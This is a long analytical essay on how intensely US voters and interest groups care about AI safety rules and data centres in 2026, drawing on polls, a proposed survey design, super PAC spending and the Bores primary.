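This survey covered political insiders, not voters, so it shows what staff believed about the public. Staff who answer a news outlet's questions may also differ from those who don't. One row of the results looks wrong, since crime scored 9% overall but only 2% among Democrats and 6% among Republicans.

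The question also leaves out any issue that a respondent ranked below third. Someone who had heard complaints about data centres raising electricity bills might have chosen energy or the cost of living instead. The survey was also done before the autumn campaign and the November votes on data centres, which may have changed some minds.

Even so, a legislator advised by these staff in April would have had little reason to fear losing votes over an AI safety rule, whichever side she took. Her own views, her party and the lobbyists she met could then have had more influence on her decision.

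### When a machine writes the letter

For most people, the main burden of sending a letter is the time it takes to write. Language models can reduce that time to a few seconds, which makes a letter weaker evidence that the sender cares.

Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 residents care a lot about pool fences. Before language models, 40% of those 50 write to the council, as do 1% of the other 950. The council receives about 30 letters, two-thirds of them from people who care a lot. Then a campaign builds a website that writes a different letter for each visitor who clicks a button. Now 60% of the people who care a lot send a letter, and so do 20% of the others. The council receives 220 letters, but only 30 (14%) come from people who care a lot.

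Campaigns have long supplied form letters, but staff can recognise identical wording and treat the letters as one campaign. A language model can word each letter differently, and it can write letters in the names of people who don't exist or who never agreed to send one. Some staff interviewed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues said they could tell whether a message came from a resident of the district, but a name and address do not prove that the resident wrote the letter.

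In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed roughly 7,000 American state legislators about six issues to test whether they would treat machine-written messages differently. People wrote some of the messages, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the others. Legislators replied to the machine-written messages almost as often as to the human-written ones. A reply does not show that an office counted the message as a sign of public opinion, since offices answer a lot of mail routinely. But newer models write more convincingly than GPT-3, so offices probably have even less chance now of telling machine-written messages from human-written ones by the text alone.

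Offices could protect themselves from letter campaigns by giving less weight to all written messages, but people who spent an hour on their own letter would then lose influence too. Visits and meetings would count for more, which would favour people who have free time and live nearby.

### Actions a researcher can count

Although each kind of record is incomplete, records of what people did are usually better evidence than their memories, because people overstate their activism in surveys.

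| Action | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with officials | Which side makes contact more often | Who wrote the messages, or whether the senders would change their votes |
| Small donations | How many people gave up some money | How much non-donors care, or whether rich and poor donors made equal sacrifices |
| Membership | How many people a group can reach and mobilise | Whether they joined for the policy or for benefits such as insurance |
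| Attendance at hearings | How many people gave up their time | What people think if they had to work, had children to look after or never heard about the hearing |
| Public comments on a proposed rule | Which objections and interests exist | How many people hold each view, since one sender can submit many comments |
| Turnout | How many people took the trouble to vote | Which issue brought them, unless the ballot had only one question |

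A count of letters also has to be compared with a poll to show how intense each side is. If 300 supporters and 300 opponents of a fence rule write to the council, the two sides look equally intense. But if 7,000 residents favour the rule and 3,000 oppose it, about 4% of supporters wrote and 10% of opponents did. Neither the letters nor the poll alone would reveal that difference.

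## How much do people care about AI safety rules?

Polls show fairly clearly that most US voters favour AI safety rules. Pollsters have also asked how much AI matters to people's votes, but one result is 1% and another is 56%. Most of these questions do not mention safety rules.

### How many people favour the rules

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in the subject, but it published the full wording of its questions. It recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting cannot correct for every difference between these volunteers and other voters, so the true error may be larger than the stated margin of 4.2 percentage points.

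Most of the policy questions offered a choice between two approaches. The first would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control. The second would have no regulation and leave users responsible for anything illegal they did. Respondents preferred the first by 78% to 8%, and 14% were not sure.

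The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. The last column below applies the earlier break-even test. It shows how many times more likely opponents would have to be to abandon a legislator than supporters are before the opponents prevailed.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For | Against | Not sure | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | 9.8 |
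| Mandatory safety testing before release | Oppose it | 71% | 13% | 16% | 5.5 |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 12% | 3.6 |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | A light touch | 68% | 20% | 12% | 3.4 |
| Formal review before release | Oppose it | 65% | 19% | 16% | 3.4 |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% | 3.0 |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | 2.6 |
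| Federal national-security testing | Oppose it | 59% | 23% | 18% | 2.6 |

If opponents were 4.3 times as likely to act as supporters, as they were on gun permits in 2011, they would defeat six of these eight proposals, but not mandatory testing or mandatory standards. The wording matters as much as the policy. Testing a model before release and formally reviewing it before release are similar ideas, but opponents would need a much bigger advantage to defeat testing.

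Three statements in the same survey drew even more support: 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. These figures are weaker evidence than the forced choices, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and the off-switch question mentioned no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute notes that it did not specify how the switch would work.

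Support differs little by party. Mandatory standards were chosen over no regulation by 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. Each of the eight oversight measures in the AI Policy Institute's chart had more than 65% support among Republicans. The institute says this is true of every measure, but elsewhere it reports 61% Republican support for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating standards with allied countries. Only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them continue indefinitely.

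### How well the support survives objections

Even if everyone who was unsure had opposed oversight, a majority would have supported it on all eight questions, with the closest result 59% to 41%. A campaign could reduce support further. Support for Washington's background-check measure fell by 13 points between an April poll and the vote. The same fall would leave support at 58% for mandatory testing of AI models and 46% for national-security testing.

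The AI Policy Institute says that it paired most options with their strongest objection. By its own description, though, the only point it included in the no-regulation option was that users would be responsible for illegal activity, which few opponents of regulation would choose as their best argument. In its introduction, the institute summarises a better argument, which is that early rules could sacrifice AI's benefits and let China get ahead. The benefits it lists are faster drug discovery, wider access to legal and medical expertise, and help for small businesses to do what once took a large firm.

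Its question about whether to focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities is closer to that argument. The safety side still won by more than three to one, but its support was 9 points lower than in the question about regulation, and 19% chose opportunities, compared with 8% who chose no regulation. The questions differ in other ways too, but some support for oversight probably depends on how unattractive the alternative is.

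Concern about rival countries may lead people to support some AI rules. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support controls on exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries (72% to 61%) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). A voter who fears China may therefore want the government to test American models. To find out whether she would still want this if it delayed their release, a pollster would have to tell her how long the tests might take and that Chinese companies could use the time to catch up.

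Answers can also depend on the options offered without being shallow. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the choice was between the ban and mandatory standards, only 21% did. At least 42% of respondents must therefore have chosen the ban the first time but not the second, which is consistent if they prefer standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation.

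Support for required federal review was weakest among young voters. Among likely voters aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred it to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of the whole sample. Each age group contained about 200 to 400 people, so the true gap could be several points larger or smaller.

### Why the same public yields 1% and 56%

A person can favour a rule but hardly think about it when voting. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts which single issue Congress should make a top priority. Pew's October survey asked registered voters to rate 16 issues one at a time. An AP-NORC poll, reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* (2026), asked what the next Congress should treat as a high priority, with new laws regulating AI among the options.

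Two other polls surveyed people who had voted in November. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gives the figures from NBC News's exit poll, which asked how much data centres had mattered to people's votes for Congress. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a webinar in which Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported his firm's post-election poll. For comparison, CBS News (2026) reports which groups in its own exit poll called the cost of living crucial.

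| Source | What voters said | AI or data centres | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | The one issue Congress should make a top priority | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
| Pew Research Center, October | "Very important" to their vote | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, in National Herald, before the election | New AI laws should be a high priority | About 40% | Lower living costs, about 80% |
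| NBC exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin, November | Data centres were "crucial" to their vote, or a "major" factor | 23% and 33%, or 56% together | Most women called the cost of living crucial (CBS News) |
| Cygnal, in Mills, November | What drove their vote | 1% | AI was the lowest option |

The biggest cause of the difference is whether people have to choose between issues. When voters can name only one, AI rarely ranks above the economy. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

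The war with Iran shows how much difference this makes. Only 2% of voters in the Navigator Research survey chose it as the top priority in May. In October, 47% of registered voters told Gallup that the war was extremely important to their vote and another 30% said it was very important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Opinion may have shifted in those five months, and Navigator surveyed only contested districts, but the difference in method probably explains most of the gap. Housing, like AI, scored 1% in Navigator's survey, but a renter who cannot afford her flat may well have chosen the cost of living instead. The 1% for AI is likewise a poor guide to how many people care about it at all.

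Ratings, by contrast, overstate how much people care. The percentages for Pew's 16 issues imply that the average registered voter called about eight of them very important. AI's 44% was below the average of 51% and ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy. In Gallup's October survey, 29% of voters called even the lowest-ranked of 11 topics, climate change, extremely important.

Exit poll respondents could call several issues crucial and were describing a vote they had already cast, so the poll probably exaggerates the influence of data centres. Its 56% therefore does not contradict Buchanan's 1%. A voter might give the cost of living a weight of 0.50, democracy 0.30, healthcare 0.15 and AI 0.05. She would name the cost of living if asked for one issue, but she may sincerely call AI very important, or a major factor in her vote, if asked about it alone. AI's weight is so small, however, that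 it would change her vote only if she found the candidates almost equal on everything else.

Some polls did not let voters choose AI as their top issue. In February, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters which of eight issues, from the economy to climate change, would matter most to their vote, and AI was not on the list.

The AP-NORC question is the most useful of these for judging support for regulation, because it was about new laws. If about 40% of voters want those laws to be a high priority and roughly 70% favour mandatory testing, then a little over half of the rules' supporters may consider them a high priority. This estimate combines two different polls, and it holds only if people who want new AI laws have safety rules in mind, when some may want laws to protect jobs. Voters who call the laws a high priority also wouldn't necessarily desert a candidate over them,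 since about half of voters gave the same priority to reducing the budget deficit.

The share of a legislator's voters who would change their vote is probably much closer to 1% than 56%. Even 1% could decide a very close race if those voters all wanted the same thing and the candidates disagreed about it, but the Cygnal and Navigator figures do not show which side these voters were on.

### What people mean when they say that AI matters

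The exit poll was about data centres rather than AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, but Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as being about data centres and do not mention AI. Punchbowl's April survey of congressional staff also combined AI and data centres into one issue. A farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried that AI threatens humanity could give the same answer to such a question.

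Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which two researchers asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. One of these respondents wanted AI "a lot more developed and proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale.

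So distrust of AI made up about a fifth of the reasons in these four groups. If the same were true of the 23% of voters who called data centres crucial, about 5% of all voters would have treated distrust of AI as crucial to their vote. This estimate is very rough, because people could give several reasons and those who called the issue crucial may differ from adults in general. Still, it suggests that the exit poll measured concern about water, noise and electricity more than concern about the safety of AI models.

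Opposition to data centres might still reflect an unstated fear of AI. According to CBS News, a majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one. A data centre is also the only part of the AI industry that most people can object to at a public meeting. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings stand for people's fear of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods, as well as for rising energy prices. His group campaigns on AI, so he has a reason to read the results this way.

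Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing faster than they could control. Buchanan's poll fits this description. Mills reports that the same voters who put AI last among the reasons for their vote placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

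Diffuse anger of this kind could help a politician pass a safety rule, because few voters would object, but it gives her less reason to insist on a particular one. A voter who wants something done about AI may be just as satisfied by a tax on data centres or a fund for retraining workers as by tests for biological-weapons risks. The 84% who agreed that Congress should make sure the risk of losing control is addressed had just heard a pollster describe that risk. The number of voters who bring up catastrophic harm themselves when asked what concerns them about AI would be a better measure of how many worry about it.

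### Which side feels more strongly

Surveys on AI have found the opposite of the pattern on gun permits, where the smaller side acted more. A similar pattern for AI might have shown up as a small group of enthusiasts with very strong feelings.

When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters how they felt about the growth of AI, 34% said they were mostly concerned and 22% somewhat concerned. Only 5% were mostly excited and 13% somewhat excited, with the rest neutral or not sure. Concerned voters outnumbered excited ones by three to one, but among those who answered "mostly," the ratio was almost seven to one.

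The same is true of data centres. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) surveyed 3,915 likely voters from 27 to 30 October. It found that 32% thought building new data centres was very bad for the country and 20% somewhat bad, while 9% thought it was very good and 17% somewhat good. Critics outnumbered supporters and were more likely to choose the strongest answer.

Being excited about AI is different from opposing safety rules. In the institute's survey, 18% of voters were excited about AI but only 8% chose no regulation over mandatory standards, so at least 10% were excited but did not choose that option. The strongest opponents of a testing law may be too few to measure reliably in a survey of 1,000. If 13% oppose mandatory testing and one in twenty of those would base their vote on it, the sample would include only six or seven of them.

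Strong feelings are also a poor predictor of action, as the surveys on gun permits showed. The polls on AI make it unlikely that a large group of voters strongly opposes safety rules, but they don't show that the rules' supporters would do anything to get them. If Congress rejects a testing law that 71% of voters favour, weak commitment among supporters or pressure from companies would be a more likely explanation than fear of an angry minority of voters.

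### Party, age and turnout

Democratic and Republican voters differ more about how important AI is than about whether to regulate it. In Pew's October survey, 54% of voters who preferred Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who preferred Republicans. AI ranked ninth of 16 issues among voters who preferred Democrats and twelfth among those who preferred Republicans.

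Part of that 20-point gap has little to do with AI. Across all 16 issues, an average of 59% of Democratic voters and 46% of Republican voters chose "very important", a gap of 13 points. Gallup's October survey also found Democrats more likely to rate issues as highly important, according to UA.News. The average is an imperfect baseline because the list included issues that currently concern mainly Democrats, such as investigations into the Trump administration. But it suggests that the part of the gap specific to AI is closer to 7 points than to 20.

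The party that is out of power may also be more worried in general. Pew Research Center reports that since 2022, when a Democrat was president, the share of Democratic voters who call the economy very important has risen by 23 points, while the Republican share has fallen by 10. The partisan gap on AI could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

For now, a Republican legislator who opposes safety rules has less to fear from her own voters than a Democrat would. Most Republican voters favour the rules, but only a third say AI is very important to their vote. Neither party can yet expect much reward for its position. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who cares a great deal about safety testing cannot easily vote for it if she sees no difference between the parties.

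Turnout probably helps the cautious side. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Older people vote more, and ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) puts those aged 65 or over at 35% of voters and those under 30 at 11%. A poll of all adults would therefore understate concern among voters. Support for an off switch was also higher among people who had voted for Trump (84%) or Harris (89%) in 2024 than among those who had not voted or had chosen someone else (76%). But everyone in these three groups said they would probably vote in 2026, so the comparison leaves out most habitual non-voters. Women were more likely than men to be concerned, by 65% to 47%.

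### Whether AI is becoming more important to voters

Pollsters can measure a trend only if they have asked the same question for some time, and many added AI to their lists only recently. Navigator Research has no figure for AI in the four rounds of its battleground survey between February 2025 and February 2026, so its 1% in May 2026 is a starting point. The survey's districts also changed in May, so comparison would have been difficult even if AI had been on the earlier lists.

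Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls in which 49% were opposed early in the year and 61% by the summer. These figures measure which side people take, not whether existing opponents came to care more or whether anyone became more interested in safety rules.

In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 74% of voters said AI would become a more important political issue. People are not especially good at forecasting politics, and answering a survey about AI probably makes them more likely to predict that it will grow in importance. AI could also become a bigger issue without doing much for safety rules, if the dispute is about electricity prices.

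### A survey that would measure both sides

A better survey would concentrate on one rule, measure each side separately and give people a chance to act. The rule could require companies to pass government safety tests before releasing their most capable AI models. The researchers would recruit 6,000 registered voters at random rather than rely on volunteers. If opinion matched the 71% to 13% split in June, the sample would include about 4,260 supporters and 780 opponents. An ordinary poll of 1,000 would include only about 130 opponents, too few to study closely.

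Interviewers would first ask people to name, in their own words, the issues that matter most to their vote, before mentioning AI. They would then ask those who named AI what concerned them about it. They would ask everyone for an opinion on the testing rule only after that, with "don't know" as an option.

A third of the sample, chosen at random, would see a plain description of the rule. Another third would also read the best arguments on both sides, including a possible six-month delay and the risk of losing ground to China. The rest would see the rule worded like a real bill, with exceptions and penalties. With 2,000 people in each group, the researchers could measure the effect of the arguments or the legal wording to within about three percentage points. To find out how much data centres add to concern about AI, they could ask half the sample to rate the importance of "AI" and the other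 half to rate "AI and data centres".

Each respondent would then see five pairs of invented candidates and, for each pair, vote for one or stay at home. The profiles would show party and positions on the testing rule, local data centres and living costs, because AI would look decisive if the candidates differed only on AI. The researchers would estimate how much less likely supporters and opponents of the rule each are to vote for a candidate who disagrees with them about it. A quadratic vote on ten issues could follow, with safety tests, job losses, children's use of chatbots and data centres listed separately so that people had to decide which of their worries about AI to spend credits on.

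Every respondent would enter a lottery for 60 prizes of $100 and could promise part of any prize to a group that campaigns for mandatory testing or to one that campaigns against it. Four months later, the researchers would invite the same people to write to their senators about a real bill and count who did. Respondents would have to type the message on the survey page, with pasting turned off, so that writing took some effort. If respondents agreed, the researchers would also check public records to see who voted in the next election.

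Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish the result that would count as an intense minority. With 71% in favour and 13% against, opponents would have to be about 5.5 times as likely to act as supporters to match them in number. Suppose 4% of supporters and 12% of opponents wrote to their senators. Every 1,000 voters would then send 28 letters for the rule and 16 against, even though opponents were three times as likely to write. If only 1% of supporters wrote, there would be 7 letters for the rule and 16 against. The researchers could tell these cases apart even if only 44% of the sample took part in the second round, as in the study by Cavaillé and colleagues. About 345 opponents would remain, enough to measure a 12% response to within 3.5 percentage points.

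## Who cares most in AI politics, and what did they win in the 2026 US elections?

Gun owners write letters about gun laws and vote on the issue, and people who live beside a planned wind farm turn up to object. AI safety rules also have determined opponents, but few seem to be ordinary voters. Much of the money and effort in AI politics in 2026 came from technology investors and company founders, AI safety campaigners, and residents who did not want a data centre nearby.

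### How many voters oppose AI rules?

The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, in which 81% preferred guardrails on AI and 6% preferred no regulation. This gives a break-even ratio of 13.5, meaning that opponents would have to be 13.5 times as likely as supporters to desert a senator over the issue for the two losses to be equal. In ten toss-up House districts, the split was 81% to 8% and the ratio was about 10. By comparison, opponents of gun permits were only 4.3 times as active as supporters.

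Even if all of the 6% voted solely on AI regulation, 7.4% of the supporters could cancel out their votes by doing the same.

The institute's June survey suggested that asking people to choose between guardrails and no regulation overstates majority support. Another 13% of the February sample chose neither option. If a campaign against regulation won all of them over, opponents would make up 19% of the sample and the ratio of supporters to opponents would fall to 4.3, about the same as the gap in activity over gun permits.

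Given these poll results, a senator from one of these states is unlikely to reject basic guardrails for fear of a large bloc of hostile voters. But the poll does not show that voters who support guardrails would punish her for rejecting them.

### Investors and company founders

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. By April, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according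 to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

These four donors come close to what Olson called a privileged group. Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI companies, so a law that held back the industry could cost them far more than they gave. They can pay for a national campaign on their own. The donors' $75 million shows that they care, but it doesn't measure how many voters agree with them.

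Some of these donors were also sensitive to criticism. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### Safety advocates and AI employees

The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour stricter regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with the Republican Chris Stewart. It says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections.

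Anthropic, another AI company, gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, had raised, according to Scripps News (2026). But Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly by covering costs that other donors would otherwise have paid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

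In one New York race, described below, some AI employees also gave more than $450,000 of their own money directly to a candidate who wanted stronger rules. Federal law caps what one person may give a candidate, so at least dozens of people must have contributed. Employees can also pressure their managers, as the objections to Brockman's gift showed, and this influence does not depend on how many votes they have.

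This side is also a small group that cares a great deal, which complicates the comparison with gun control. Supporters of gun laws had no organization to match the NRA for decades, whereas a network supporting AI regulation outspent its main rival within about a year of starting.

### Residents who oppose data centres

Far more people object to data centres than belong to either network. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. The survey found that 49% opposed building new data centres in their area, 21% supported it, and the rest were neutral. The 31% who strongly opposed it outnumbered all the supporters.

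Pew Research Center asked registered voters in the autumn how they felt about political leaders who support building data centres near them. Of these voters, 43% disliked such leaders "a lot" and 3% liked them a lot. Strong dislike was more common among voters who preferred Democratic candidates (58%) than among those who preferred Republicans (26%). In the Republican group, 42% neither liked nor disliked this in a leader.

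Neither survey counts the neighbours of actual projects, and answering a pollster takes little effort. The CBS News exit poll found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. Citizens petitioned for most of the year's local measures on data centres, which is a better sign of intensity. These residents mainly want to stop or limit construction, or to avoid paying for it through their electricity bills. They have much less money than the companies, but they can vote in the places where projects are approved or rejected.

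### Does AI fit the gun and wind cases?

The table compares the four disputes by who stands in the way of what most people tell pollsters they want.

| | Gun permits | Wind farms | Data centres | Safety rules for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people favour | A permit law | Wind power in general | No new data centre nearby, among those who take a side | Safety standards and testing |
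| Who resists it | Gun owners and the groups they join | Some of the neighbours | Developers, technology firms and some local officials | Some AI investors and company founders |
| Their main source of power | Votes, letters and donations | Hearings, lawsuits and local votes | Money, jobs and tax revenue | Money and lobbying |
| Closest explanation | Intense minority | Intense minority or local majority | Organised interest | Organised interest |

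Data centres burden their neighbours much as wind farms do, but most people say they like wind power, while opponents of data centres outnumber supporters by more than two to one. An objector at a data centre hearing is therefore more likely than one at a wind farm hearing to speak for most of the town.

Safety rules for AI models resemble the pool example in the first section more closely than they resemble guns or wind. In that example, a dozen pool builders fear lower sales and can afford lobbyists. A legislator facing such a group worries about the advertisements it could buy. The votes she could lose would mostly come from people persuaded by those advertisements, who may have no opinion on AI.

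### Why the win rates mislead

Both networks backed candidates from both parties. NDTV Profit gives the totals, with two races still undecided.

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 | 85% |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 | 59% |

A separate tracker, Tech Influence Watch, put spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the sum of these two totals. Its figure is lower partly because it leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

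A group can easily get a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If it backed 40 certain winners and eight outsiders who each had a one-in-eight chance, it could expect 41 wins out of 48 even if its money had no effect. Measuring the money's effect requires comparing how the candidates did with how they would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published five days before the vote, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which voters choose a party's candidate. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who wins the seat, so money spent there can matter. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat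 who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee.

The industry's largest spending on a close general election was in South Carolina. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, and Building the Future, a pro-data-centre committee, spent $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Republicans backed by Leading the Future also lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina.

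Republicans were losing everywhere, so these defeats don't prove that the money was useless. Voters also didn't always reject the industry's candidate. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Public First, the network that wanted stricter rules, spent about $857,000 on his Republican opponent, Scott Singer, but Moskowitz won.

Helping to elect a candidate may not get donors the policy they want. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Donors may still get a hearing from the people they helped, and that can be enough to weaken a bill.

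### The Bores primary

The AI networks fought their largest battle in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary on 23 June effectively chose the next member of Congress. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI transparency. He campaigned for independent safety testing of the most advanced models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. He later proposed taxing AI use and shares in AI companies to pay people whose jobs AI replaced.

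Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes Bores as an underdog from the start. His main rival, Micah Lasher, was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, who held the seat, and had worked for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. Nadler and Hochul both endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, the former New York City mayor, put at least $10 million behind him.

Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and spent more than $8 million against Bores, the only candidate it had opposed by the primary. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees, rather than for wanting to regulate AI. The attack brought him national publicity and money from the other side, with super PACs that favoured AI safety spending more than $19 million to support him.

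| Group | Spent on Bores | Backers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | More than $13 million | Part of the Public First network |
| You Can Push Back | $3.3 million | The crypto executive Chris Larsen |
| DREAM NYC | $2.5 million | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety |

Public First's share was about $15 million, according to other reports. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making this the year's most expensive House primary.

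Lasher won with about 39% of the vote. Bores received 34%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*, though Transformer reported 35% before the count was complete. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8%.

The side that wanted regulation outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and lost. But Bores's opponents also had $10 million from Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that brings spending on Lasher's side to about $18 million, close to what the safety groups spent. Bloomberg's money paid for advertising, though his support may have had nothing to do with AI.

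The effect of the AI money is unclear. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, while polls in May put the gap at four points or less, with some showing him ahead. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, so at least part of the change came from other candidates falling behind. Bores may have gained from the publicity, from the $19 million or from becoming better known as the campaign went on.

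The result is also weak evidence of how many voters would choose a candidate because of AI safety, since a Democrat worried about AI could vote for Lasher without feeling that she had abandoned the issue. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

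Leading the Future probably wanted to influence more than one seat. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which served as a warning to other politicians not to cross the industry. In Transformer's view, Leading the Future was trying to make a similar example of Bores. If the warning works, it will mainly discourage legislators from sponsoring bills, and election results cannot show how many decide not to. But Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

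### Did AI win Ohio and Texas for the Democrats?

Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio in November after campaigning against data centres. According to Fox 2 Detroit, one of his advertisements called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown beat him by 50% to 45.1% in a state that Donald Trump had carried three times. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted an immediate moratorium on data centres, unseated Governor Greg Abbott.

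Other winners campaigned on AI too. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who each wrote a major state AI law, won seats in the House with help from Public First. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists several more Democrats who campaigned on voters' unease about data centres, including Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and Paige Cognetti in Pennsylvania.

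But Miller and colleagues also describe a national wave in which Democrats won places they previously could not win. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and Graham lost it by more than four. Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas. A swing that large would have elected many Democrats who had talked about data centres even if none of their voters cared about the subject.

The exit polls do not show which of the two explanations is right. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but this could happen even if the issue changed nobody's vote. In Pew's survey, 75% of Democratic voters and 44% of Republican voters disliked leaders who support local data centres. If both parties had the same number of voters and everyone voted by party, Democrats would win about 63% of the voters who disliked such leaders.

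In Ohio, Brown led Husted by five points, a lead that would have disappeared if about 25 of every 1,000 voters had switched from Brown to Husted. If data centres made 10 of every 1,000 voters switch from Husted to Brown, in line with the 1% who told the pollster Cygnal that AI drove their vote, that would account for about two of the five points. The true number could be higher in Ohio, which has more than 250 data centres, or close to zero. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University who helped run a state poll on the subject, told Fox 2 Detroit that it was difficult to draw "a direct causal line" to candidates' defeats. He thought that concern about data centres was linked to concern about the cost of living, household energy bills and local taxes.

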